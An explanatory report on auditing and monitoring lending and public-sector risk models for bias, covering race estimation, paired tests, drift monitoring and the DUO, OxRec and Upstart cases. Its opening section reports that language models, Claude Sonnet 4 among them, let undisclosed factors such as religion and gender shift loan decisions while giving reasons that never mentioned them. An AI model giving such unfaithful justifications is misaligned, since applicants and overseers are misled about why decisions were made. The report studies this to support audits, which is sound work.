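They found such factors in all seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the first case and as outweighed by other strengths in the second, and it did not mention religion in either. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Five models favoured women in loan decisions by 1.5 to 2.8 points without disclosing it. Two approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often.

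All the hidden effects of gender favoured women, and all those of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. In the 2024 mortgage experiment by Bowen, Price and colleagues, by contrast, models treated Black applicants worse. The two studies used different models and different applications, so they don't show a trend, but a lender cannot assume it knows which groups a model favours.

The method is fairly reliable. It detected the bias in 34 of 40 cases where the researchers had secretly instructed a model to be biased. A third of the individual findings are weaker because their 95% confidence intervals included zero. The altered applications may also have differed in more than the intended factor, although the researchers discarded the worst of them. However, the method could undercount undisclosed factors, because the researchers counted a factor as disclosed even if the model mentioned it only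 to dismiss it as irrelevant and it had changed the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors far more often than the other models, and in loan decisions it typically called them irrelevant.

These results fit research from 2025, cited by Arcuschin and colleagues, in which models gave coherent justifications that contradicted one another. In another 2025 study, models asked for the smallest change that would alter their answer often named one that was too large or too small, so a language model is a doubtful source of advice for refused applicants. Some researchers argue, more hopefully, that written reasoning is more trustworthy when a task is too hard to solve without it, but a yes-or-no loan decision may not be hard enough. A model with extra training in reasoning had as many hidden biases in loan decisions as a closely related model without it.

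Newer models may behave differently. But a lender that copies a model's reasoning into its refusal letters without running paired tests of this kind may be unknowingly giving applicants false reasons.

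## How is an audit for bias carried out?

An audit for bias measures how a system treats different groups of people and tests whether there is a good reason for any difference. The auditor chooses a decision and a harm to examine, selects the groups and measures, obtains data, checks the software, measures the differences, tests whether they are justified and reports the results. Auditors have examined the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, several times, and each new source of data changed what they could conclude.

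### Choosing the decision, the harm and the measure

A high risk score harmed a DUO student only when it led the agency to send inspectors to the student's home or accuse the student of misusing a grant. After the scoring, employees went down a list of students in order of score and picked by hand whom to investigate. An auditor who compared only the scores would miss this manual selection.

The measure an auditor uses depends largely on the harm being audited. If the harm is that honest students are inspected, the auditor compares how often that happened in each group. If the harm is that people who would have repaid a loan are refused one, the auditor needs to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which the lender never sees. Auditors should choose the groups and measures before they look at the results, because anyone who tries enough of them can find a gap, or a comparison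 that shows none.

US lenders have audited themselves for bias for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how these audits are done. Many lenders first rank their models by risk and give the most thorough tests to those that most directly affect customers. Staff then check whether each input has a plausible link to creditworthiness and whether it correlates closely with a protected trait. Beyond these steps, methods vary widely. The researchers approached more than 100 people, and those who agreed to talk may work for the more conscientious lenders.

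### Who audits, and what they can see

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only, from test cases or from people affected | Whether changing one input changes the result | How often this happens among real cases |
| Records of real people's inputs, scores, decisions and outcomes | How large the gaps are and at which stage they arise | Whether the software follows its specification, unless the auditor also has the formula |
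| The model and its code | What the system does with any possible input, and whether the software has faults | How many people a fault affects, unless the auditor also has records |

A system's owner has the best access to it but also the most to lose if an audit finds bias. Black and colleagues found that lenders audited for bias mainly because regulators examined them. US financial regulators can inspect lenders routinely, without a complaint, whereas the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints.

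A hired auditor depends on what the client hands over. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation commissioned by DUO, warns in *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024) that it could not tell whether it had received every relevant document.

Journalists usually start from outside the organization that uses the system, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. Dutch reporters asked lawyers about the students they had helped in disputes with DUO, and learned that 367 of 376 had a migration background. People who hire lawyers are not a random sample, but official figures later confirmed the pattern, showing that students with a non-European background filed 79% to 85% of formal objections in the years examined.

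Academic researchers often need the company's cooperation. For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) obtained every input to an online lender's model and the repayment records of 79,251 loans. The lender withheld the risk score, so they trained their own model on the same inputs to study how the score probably behaved.

Publishing a formula is not enough to reveal a disparity. DUO's three criteria had been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court rulings. Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, the ministry, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about possible bias before the scandal. The formula did not mention origin, and none of these groups had data on who received the high scores.

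### Checking the software against its specification

An auditor with the specification can write a second version of the calculation, run both versions on the same cases and look for differences. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security did this with OxRec. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the inspectorate also read the design documents and the history of changes to the code, which showed that the faults dated from the launch.

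The Inspectorate also compared the software with the manuals. The manuals for the three sexual offence tools tell users to calculate a combined score when they apply more than one, but the probation software could not do this. Each tool worked correctly by itself, so testing them separately would not have revealed the omission.

An auditor should also look at what the institution tells its staff about its tools. In an internal podcast, probation officers heard that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. The final judgement matched the tools' results in about 80% of cases. This agreement alone does not prove that officers deferred to the tools, but the podcast makes deference more likely.

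### Estimating race from a name and an address

US lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race unless the loan is a mortgage. To measure gaps in other loans, they and their regulators use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a surname and an address. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

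P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) ]

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of that group's members who live in area g. The sum covers all groups. With only two groups and invented figures, the calculation for one applicant looks like this:

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the applicant's surname | 40% | 60% |
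| Share of the group living in the applicant's area | 6 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Product (× 100,000) | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Estimated probability | 80% | 20% |

If the applicant moved to an area where 1 in every 100,000 Black people and 3 in every 100,000 white people live, the estimated probability of being Black would fall to 18%, and the method would probably count the applicant as white.

*STRATA* (2025) reports that Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) mislabelled the race of 15.1% of Florida voters, and cites research that it often labels members of minorities in affluent areas as white. BISG also assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. Greengard and Gelman (2023) show in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* that this assumption is false and that the resulting errors are systematic. For example, relatives who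 share a surname often live near one another.

Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names. Among 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race, it labelled 32% of the Black voters as white (140,072 of 433,825). About a fifth of the people it labelled Black were white.

Errors in estimating race can shrink or inflate a measured gap. Mixing white people into the group labelled Black makes the two groups look more alike. But people who live in mostly Black areas are more likely to be labelled Black, and an address can affect the outcome directly. Xin and colleagues matched voters to average car insurance premiums for their postal area, age and sex. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' by stated race, but $3.42 higher by estimated race. Mixing alone would have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the effect of address more than offset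 that reduction. Because these premiums varied only by area, age and sex, address probably had a stronger effect than it would for most loans.

The error went the other way for small-business loans, where *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that BISG understated the racial gap in approvals by 43%.

Part of the problem is how auditors turn probabilities into approval rates. They can give each person the most likely label, keep only people whose probability exceeds a threshold, or count an applicant with an 80% probability of being Black as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. This last method, called weighting, can give badly wrong results even when the probabilities are right. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. Half of all applicants have an 80% probability of being Black, and the other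 half have a 20% probability. The lender approves 64% of the first half and 76% of the second. Weighting then gives approval rates of 66.4% for Black applicants and 73.6% for white ones, a gap of about 7 points instead of 20.

According to *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), the standard method of estimating these disparities is biased unless race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded facts. This condition fails if, among such people, approval rates still differ by race.

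Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, recommend regressing approvals on the probabilities. In the example, approval falls by 12 points as the probability of being Black rises by 60 points, so a rise from 0% to 100% corresponds to a 20-point fall, which is the true gap. This works only if names and addresses are related to approval solely through race. Addresses often fail this condition, so the researchers also propose a version that uses only surnames. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgage data, their approach cut the typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. All three work at the company Stratyfy, so an independent test would be useful. A lender that also makes mortgages could run one, because US law requires lenders to collect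 mortgage applicants' race.

### Counting groups without identifying anyone

DUO did not have to guess at students' origins. It sent its records to Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which knows where people and their parents were born. The office returned totals for 1,401 groups of students, such as those whom the score had rated high risk, rounded to the nearest ten. The auditors never learned any individual's origin. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals, which covered more than 300,000 students, to follow the disparity through each stage. The figures for 2014 compare students with a non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin:

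| Stage | How many times as likely |
|---|---|
| Rated high risk by the score | 2.0 |
| Selected for a home visit | 6.2 |
| Visited, with no misuse found | 3.0 |

Most of the disparity in visits arose after the algorithm had rated students' risk. Among students rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice by individual employees and identified the written instructions as a possible cause. For example, the instructions excluded student residences from home visits and gave registration at a relative's address as a reason to investigate.

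The instructions also used distance from the parents a second time. In 2014, students who shared a postcode with their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average, but were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a visit. Algorithm Audit recommended that DUO stop using the same criterion at more than one stage.

Holstege and colleagues tested whether an auditor without any data on origin could have found the problem. Their software starts with all students in one group, and repeatedly splits the group in which the risk ratings vary most. It stops before the groups get too small. To avoid mistaking chance patterns for bias, they formed the groups from 80% of the students, tested the differences on the other 20%, and set a stricter standard of proof to allow for the number of comparisons. For 2014 they found three groups:

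| Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The last column comes from the official totals, which the clustering software did not use. Without them, an auditor would have learned only that vocational students living near their parents got high scores, which was already clear from DUO's formula. Someone would still have had to suspect a link with migration. The software would have flagged this group even if the high scores had been fully justified. Clustering is more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, where nobody can tell from the formula who gets high scores. It can suggest where to look but, as Holstege and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot establish discrimination by itself.

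### When a gap could be chance

The official totals covered every student in the populations examined, so chance in drawing a sample could not explain the gaps. Most auditors work with samples. Suppose one draws 400 applicants from each of two groups, and the lender approves about half of each. The standard error of the difference between the two approval rates is

√(0.5 × 0.5/400 + 0.5 × 0.5/400) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

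A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, on either side of the measured gap. If the lender approved 52% of one sample and 46% of the other, the gap would be 6 points and the interval would run from −1 to 13. The lender might treat the groups equally or very differently, and the samples are too small to show which. Only a gap of more than about 7 points would be statistically significant.

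With 400 people per group, an auditor using this test would detect a true gap of 7 points in only about half of all samples. The true gap must be about 10 points for the chance of detection to reach 80%. To distinguish a measured gap of 2 points from chance, the auditor needs about 4,800 people per group. A larger sample does not remove errors in estimated race, because they push the result in the same direction at any sample size.

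Bias is much harder to detect in small groups. If the auditor divides the 800 applicants by sex, four ethnic groups and three age bands, each of the 24 groups has about 33 people, and a gap between two of them must exceed 24 points to be statistically significant. But ignoring combinations of traits can hide bias completely. If a lender approves 60% of Black men and white women but only 40% of Black women and white men, and the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 50% for each race and each sex.

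Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 95% level, an auditor has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap when none exists. The auditor can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, but this makes real gaps harder to detect.

### Paired testing

In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that differ only in a protected trait or in something that signals it, such as a name. Testing human loan officers this way means sending two people with matching finances, but an auditor can repeat the test on software thousands of times. The 2024 mortgage experiment by Bowen, Price and colleagues was a paired test.

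An auditor can detect smaller gaps with paired applications than with separate samples, because the two versions of each application are compared directly. Suppose an auditor submits 400 applications, each in a white and a Black version, and the decision differs between versions in 30 of them, favouring the white version 22 times and the Black version 8 times. The gap in approval rates is 14/400, or 3.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. This gap is statistically significant, but it would not be with two separate samples of 400.

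A language model can give different decisions on the same application when it is run twice, so the auditor should also submit some unchanged copies to measure how often this happens. An auditor who uses names to signal race should use several for each group, because a name may also suggest social class. Stating the race outright avoids this ambiguity but makes the application less realistic.

Paired testing detects disparate treatment well but can miss disparate impact entirely. Changing only the ethnicity in Dana's file would leave her score the same, because the lender's model uses her neighbourhood instead. An auditor would need records of real applicants to detect the effect.

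### Testing whether a gap is justified

One way to test whether a racial disparity in decisions is justified is to compare applicants with the same risk factors and see whether race still predicts the decision. Coots and colleagues explain why this test can fail for an algorithm. If the auditor leaves out some of the model's inputs, the test can overstate or understate bias. If the auditor includes all of them, race will have no remaining effect, because the model never used it. The model would pass even if it consistently misjudged one group's risk.

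The researchers compared profits instead. A lender that charges each borrower according to risk, and estimates risk correctly, should earn similar returns from every group. This lender earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. Black borrowers and men therefore got relatively favourable terms for their risk, and women got unfavourable ones. The lender's policy of seeking higher returns on riskier loans cannot explain this result, because its targets for Black borrowers and for men were among the highest. The study is good evidence about the pricing of loans the lender made, but it cannot show whether the lender refused the right people. The researchers also had to rely on estimates of race and gender.

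Algorithm Audit tested whether DUO's three criteria predicted misuse. The agency's ordinary checks could not show this because of selective labels, but the agency had also investigated 387 randomly chosen students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. Algorithm Audit found consistent support for some of the distance categories but not for age or for type of education, which was supported only in 2014.

Only 3.6% and 3.8% of the students in the two samples had misused the grant, or about 14 and 11 people. With so few cases, the auditors could easily have missed a real link, and they note that a larger sample might change the result. The samples were also too small to compare misuse by origin. If 22% of the 2014 sample had a non-European background, as in the whole population, that group's rate of misuse would have had to be more than twice the others' for the auditors to detect a difference.

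In 2014, about 60% of home visits to students with a non-European background led to a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to other students (calculated from Algorithm Audit's totals). If employees had visited students with a non-European background on weaker suspicion, one would expect the opposite. But these rates cover only the students whom employees chose to visit, and the auditors could not examine whether inspectors judged the evidence in the same way for everyone. The figures therefore don't establish that misuse was more common in one group, and they don't justify using criteria that nobody had properly tested.

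### Audits designed to reassure

An institution that wants a clean result can choose a question it already knows the answer to. In 2019, after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, DUO checked whether its risk model discriminated directly. It concluded that the model did not, because origin was not an input. Algorithm Audit found no sign that the agency had considered indirect discrimination at the time. DUO's conclusion about direct discrimination was accurate, but the disparity continued for four more years.

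Other choices can have the same effect. The auditor can examine the score but not the employees who act on it, test only broad groups, or report whichever fairness measure looks best. Holstege and colleagues point out that the law does not always require institutions to publish their audits, so outsiders may never see what an auditor left out.

An audit can be useful even when the institution being audited pays for it. DUO commissioned the 2024 audit, and the auditors still concluded that the agency had not properly justified its criteria. They also stated near the beginning that they had not assessed whether the system was lawful and had not yet been able to measure bias by origin. A useful report gives such limits, along with the size of each group and the confidence interval for each gap, so that readers can judge a finding of "no significant difference" for themselves. With two equal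 groups of n people and approval rates near 50%, a gap must exceed roughly 1.4/√n to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In a sample of 100 people per group, approval rates of 55% and 42% would therefore not differ significantly.

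## Why is a test before launch not enough, and how does continuous monitoring work?

A lender can pass a fairness audit in January and fail the same audit in December without changing its model, because its applicants or the economy may have changed. Most lenders also retrain or replace their models from time to time. Monitoring is meant to catch the effects of drift, which is a change over time in the people scored, in the outcomes or in how inputs relate to outcomes. The calculations are fairly easy, but deciding who must act on an alert is harder. One of the best documented cases of outside oversight, at the US lending company Upstart, ended in a disagreement about a similar question.

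### What changes after launch

Suppose Dana's lender starts advertising in a second city. The new applicants are younger and have shorter credit histories than the borrowers in its records, so the model ranks them less accurately. A change in the link between inputs and outcomes is harder to notice because applicants look the same as before. For example, if the government lets borrowers skip payments during a recession, a file without missed payments no longer shows that someone can pay, and more of the applicants who score 10% will default.

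Institutions also change the systems themselves. Retraining can change the weight given to every input. A vendor can replace the model in a product after its customers have tested it. Using a system for a new purpose can matter as much as changing its model, as when Broward County used a COMPAS scale meant for people on probation or parole to assess people awaiting trial.

Some measures of bias move more easily than others. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves this for the case where a group's base rate changes but the inputs of defaulters, and of good borrowers, look the same as before. Suppose a model refuses 60% of future defaulters and 10% of good borrowers in each of two groups, and the default rate then doubles in Group A:

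| | Group A, before | Group A, after | Group B, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Share refused | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Share of refused applicants who would have defaulted | 40% | 60% | 40% |

An approval gap of five percentage points has appeared, although the model is the same and still satisfies equalized odds. A growing gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has become worse. The error rates stay fixed only under the paper's assumption, which would fail in the skipped-payments example.

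### A measured case from property tax

Most research on fairness drift uses simulations, but *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) measured it in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county estimates the value of every home for property tax and uses each estimate for three years. It had long valued cheaper homes at a larger share of their sale price than expensive ones, so owners of cheaper homes paid a higher effective tax rate. In the southern suburbs in 2017, if one home sold for twice as much as another, its official value was 27% lower as a share of its sale price (calculated from Liu's estimates).

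Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of the southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The fixed values of cheap homes fell as a share of what the homes would sell for. The 27% shrank to 23% while the 2017 values were still in force.

The county meanwhile introduced a machine-learning model, first in Chicago in 2021 and then in the southern suburbs in 2023. The model removed about half of the bias against cheaper homes in Chicago but had no detectable effect on that bias in the southern suburbs. Rising prices had already removed part of the problem. Prices then stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, so the new values there were too high. An audit of only one area would have missed how much the model's effect varied.

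Liu concludes that audits should be timed to changes in the market rather than to fixed dates. The evidence that fairness changed even though the values did not is strong, but the explanation for the model's poor accuracy in the south rests partly on reconstructed models. A lender's scores differ from house prices, but the lender could apply the same idea by ordering an extra check whenever, for example, unemployment rises much faster in some areas than in others.

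### When decisions change the people scored

Someone who gets a loan may use it to train for a better job, or may end up with a debt that ruins their credit record. Either way, their file will be different when they next apply. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies how these changes affect a lender's choice between profit and fairness. Lenders usually make that choice using past data, in which approving more people from a disadvantaged group appears to reduce profit. The researchers prove that this cost can disappear after launch. When the fairness goal is to help the worst-off group, one of several goals they studied, this happens if approving a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point makes that person cheaper to lend to next time than refusing them would.

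Suppose applicants at the break-even point repay 80% of the time, that repaying a loan adds 40 points to a credit score, and that defaulting takes off 80. Approval then raises the score by 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 80 = 16 points on average, so a slightly more generous lender gets better applicants later. If a default takes off 200 points, the average change is −8, and lending more generously harms the people it was supposed to help. Valdrighi and colleagues tested their theory on real credit scores, but they had to assume how the scores respond to repayment and default instead of observing what happened to borrowers.

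They also found that monitoring only accuracy can be misleading. A lender's predictions can become more accurate because its applicants have become worse off, since people who are almost certain to default are easy to classify.

### Setting up a monitoring scheme

For every application, Dana's lender should record the inputs as the model received them, the model version, the threshold, the score, the decision, any override by an employee, and the reasons it gave the applicant. It should add the outcome later. Data on protected traits, whether reported or estimated, should sit in a separate file that loan officers cannot open. The lender should also keep a set of test applications with scores worked out by hand and rerun them after every software change. Doing this would probably have exposed OxRec's faults years earlier.

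Some measures are available at once, and others have to wait for outcomes:

| Measure, calculated for each group | When the lender can calculate it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of applicants and their average inputs | Same day | Whether the scores are still right |
| Approval rate and average interest rate | Same day | Whether the differences are justified |
| Share of decisions that staff override | Same day | Whether the overrides are any good |
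| Share of borrowers 30 days behind | After a few months | Later defaults |
| Calibration and error rates | After two years | What refused applicants would have done |

If the lender replaces its model every year, it will never have complete error rates for the model it is using. It has to use approval gaps and early missed payments as warning signs, then check how reliable they were once the complete error rates arrive. A school that scores 12-year-olds on their chance of graduating waits even longer to find out whether its predictions were right.

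The lender must also choose a window, the period each measurement covers. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply every month and the lender approves about half. The margin of error on the approval gap is about 14 percentage points for one month, 8 for a quarter and 4 for a year. A longer window gives a more precise estimate but is slower to show a change. If the gap jumps from 5 points to 15, a 12-month average will still be below 6 points a month later.

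Limits should be written down before launch, before anyone has a reason to explain away a particular result. Crossing one limit might trigger an investigation, and crossing a higher one might stop automatic refusals. Alerts should go both to the team that built the model and to someone outside it, and one named person needs the authority to stop the system. That authority does little without a fallback, as the slow pause of OxRec showed.

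### Adding up small gaps

A simple rule is to raise an alert whenever one month's gap exceeds a limit, such as 0.15 (15 percentage points). This rule can miss a smaller gap that never goes away. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from month to month instead. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applies it to the approval gap, starting from a convention among researchers that a gap below 0.10 is broadly acceptable and allowing a further 0.01 of slack:

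S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + gap_t − 0.11)

S_t is the sum in month t, starting from zero. The alert goes off when the sum exceeds 0.10. A steady gap of 0.13 adds 0.02 each month, so the sum reaches 0.10 in the fifth month and triggers the alert at 0.12 in the sixth. A rule that requires a gap above 0.15 in a single month would never raise an alert in this case.

| Steady gap | Added each month | CUSUM alert | Alert for one month above 0.15 |
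|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | nothing | never | never |
| 0.12 | 0.01 | month 11 | never |
| 0.13 | 0.02 | month 6 | never |
| 0.16 | 0.05 | month 3 | month 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | month 1 | month 1 |

The simple rule detects a gap of 0.16 sooner, so a lender might use both. The "max" in the formula keeps the sum from falling below zero. Without it, a year with a gap of 0.05 would lower the sum by 0.72, and a later gap of 0.13 would go unnoticed for about three and a half years.

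The rule cannot show whether 0.10 is the right limit. A lender with a steady gap of 0.10 would never get an alert, even if a single unjustified input caused the whole gap.

Narla tested the rule on 21 combinations of model and dataset, after adjusting each model's thresholds to reduce bias. The rule flagged nine within two steps because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 0.10. It flagged five others seven or eight steps into a simulated shift, and never flagged the remaining seven. In one of those seven, the gap rose to nearly 0.13, but too late for the sum to reach the limit. Because Narla chose the size of each shift, these results show how the rule behaves but don't measure how often real systems drift.

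### False alarms and small groups

The measured gap varies from month to month by chance, so any rule will sometimes raise a false alarm. Suppose the true gap in the example with 100 applicants per group stays at 0.05. Chance alone will push the measured gap above 0.15 about once every 13 months. By a standard approximation, the CUSUM rule will raise a false alarm only once every four or five years. If the true gap is 0.10, which the convention still accepts, the CUSUM rule will raise one about every nine months. Staff who get too many false alarms will start to ignore the alerts.

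A monitoring rule can be judged by the average time between false alarms when nothing is wrong and the average delay before an alert when something is. Raising the alert limit makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real problems. *KAISEN* (2026) reports both measures for a CUSUM on gaps in error rates in medical risk models, and describes its work as an initial probe that falls well short of a validated tool.

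Testing one gap many times produces false alarms, just as testing many groups once does. With a monthly test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 46%. According to Narla, the commercial tool Amazon SageMaker Clarify checks each window separately and raises an alert when the window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. This quickly flags a large change but doesn't add up small changes across windows.

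Small groups can make a CUSUM fail completely. If the lender records the size of the gap without its direction, chance differences never cancel out. With 25 applicants in each group, an approval rate near 50% and no true difference, the average measured gap is about 0.11, so the sum will keep rising until it triggers a false alert. Taking the largest gap among many groups makes the problem worse. Narla's COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and one model's gap in error rates was 1.00, the highest possible value. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the gap to about 0.30.

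A lender can reduce false alarms by tracking named pairs of groups, keeping a separate sum for each direction, and combining several months of data for small groups. If small groups were left out, nobody would monitor how they are treated. Reading individual files may reveal more about these groups than any statistic.

### Models that change during an audit

An audit can take months, and the owner may update the model before it ends. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) propose that the auditor approve some updates in advance. The owner supplies a sample of the current model's decisions and says what kind of model it might switch to, such as a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The auditor then looks for models of that kind with the same demographic parity gap as the current one. The owner could switch to any of these without changing the result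 of the audit. An earlier proposal required a new model to give the same answers on all the auditor's test cases, which ruled out almost any update in practice.

The auditor needs more cases if the owner wants a wider choice of models. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many cases. If there is no limit on how complex the permitted models can be, no number of cases is enough. Ajarra and Basu tested the method by replacing a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS data and by 0.8 points on data about school students.

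This approval covers only demographic parity, and only for the population the auditor sampled. A new model could approve the same share of each group as the old one but choose the wrong people in one group. A new gap between groups could also appear when different people start to apply.

To check error rates after an update, the owner can keep the old model running in the background and score the same people with both models. Any difference between the two then comes from the update, not from a change in the applicants. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) simulated such comparisons to see how reliable they are. In some of its examples, the 95% confidence intervals often missed the true size of the change, although they correctly showed that the gap between groups had grown. An auditor should therefore be more confident about the direction of a change than about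 its size. The method also needs cases with known outcomes, so a lender cannot use it on applicants it refused.

### Explanations that shift

A lender's explanations can change even if its model does not. Suppose the lender finds the main reason for a refusal by comparing the applicant with the average approved applicant, who has 0.5 missed payments and a debt share of 15%. Dana's two missed payments then add 0.90 to her sum and her debt share of 35% adds 0.60, so her letter lists missed payments first. After a recession, the average approved applicant has 1.1 missed payments. For the same application, Dana's missed payments now add only 0.54, less than the 0.60 from her debt share, so the letter lists debt first.

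Retraining adds to this effect. John (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, retrained a credit model each year on data for 2015 to 2024 that included a simulated recession, and used SHAP to rank the inputs by importance. The model's accuracy was stable (AUC 0.63 to 0.66), but about 4% to 12% of input pairs swapped places in the ranking from one year to the next (calculated from John's rank correlations). Income and employment mattered more during the recession, and credit score mattered less.

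John made the rankings steadier by comparing applicants with recent ones instead of a fixed group from the past. But an explanation should change if the model has started to rely on something else, so steadier rankings are not necessarily better. The lender can look for the cause of a change by explaining the same old applications after each update, using the same comparison group. If the reasons still change, the change comes from the model. The lender can also count how often each main reason appears in its refusal letters to each group of applicants.

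### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's online platform uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans for banks and investors. Its model considers applicants' education as well as their credit records. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more than similar applicants from elsewhere. Upstart disputed this but stopped grouping colleges by average admission test scores. It grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, and adjusted the figures so that colleges with mostly minority students were equal to others on average.

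That December, the company, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), was to end two years after the monitor's first report. The firm worked with a machine-learning company and a statistician, and published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

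Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) found that Upstart's approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. The monitor's 90% limit is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The comparison did not adjust for creditworthiness, so the gap was a reason to look for a less harmful model but did not prove discrimination. No single input seemed to act as a proxy for race, but the monitor could not rule out proxies because it could not test the combinations of inputs that the model forms internally.

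Relman Colfax's third report (2022) found the same disparity in more recent data and described two alternative models. Upstart scored its models with a confidential measure of how far their predictions of repayment were off, on which fewer points are better:

| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gap for Black applicants | smaller | within the monitor's limit |
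| Prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, which the monitor knew was untrue. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, which was as good as the existing model at predicting default alone. But Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor could only recommend a method for future updates.

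Upstart and the monitor disagreed mainly about how much accuracy Upstart should give up. The monitor estimated that the existing model's error could easily vary by 10 points from one set of data to another, and argued that an alternative model within that range would serve the business about as well. Upstart tested both models on the same data and compared their accuracy directly. This method detects smaller differences in accuracy, but it doesn't show whether they would matter in practice.

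The monitor had some evidence that a less harmful model's disadvantage might not last. In one experiment, such a model was 8.9 points worse than a comparison model on loans from the same period as its training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This evidence is weak because the experiment used a simplified version of Upstart's model, and the researchers had chosen the less harmful model's inputs partly with data from the later period. Like the rest of the analysis, the experiment also lacked outcomes for refused applicants.

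Relman Colfax, the monitor, said in its final report (2024) that Upstart had adopted nearly all its other recommendations, including tests before every update and the 90% limit. But the two disagreed about how accurate an alternative model must be. The monitor warned that if an alternative must match the existing model's accuracy exactly, a lender will rarely if ever adopt one, because it has already tuned the existing model to do well on the chosen measure. Elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". Upstart replied that its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor did not verify.

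The parties' joint announcement, Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024), says the monitor found no disparities in pricing, but the final report lists some for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, all below the monitor's limit. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* quotes Upstart calling the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge". That may be true, since the monitor had often found such gaps at other lenders, but it doesn't show whether Upstart could have used a less harmful model.

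The CFPB, the US agency for consumer finance, had also been monitoring Upstart. In 2020 it had promised not to take action against the company on certain matters. In return, Upstart had to give notice of significant changes to its model, report on how its customers and the model's performance changed over time, and test regularly for adverse impact and for accuracy by group. In April 2022 the company announced that it would add many new variables. According to the CFPB, the agency wanted time to review them, and Upstart asked to end the arrangement instead. If a company can leave oversight when it becomes inconvenient, it can avoid review just when its model is about to change.

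### Costs, and what a dashboard cannot decide

Outside monitoring is expensive. Relman Colfax reports that safeguards for Upstart's confidential data made the firm's outside tests much slower and more labour-intensive than a company's own tests or a regulator's private ones. Upstart also cited operating costs as its reason for planning to use its newest method of finding less harmful models only when a group's approval ratio fell below 80%.

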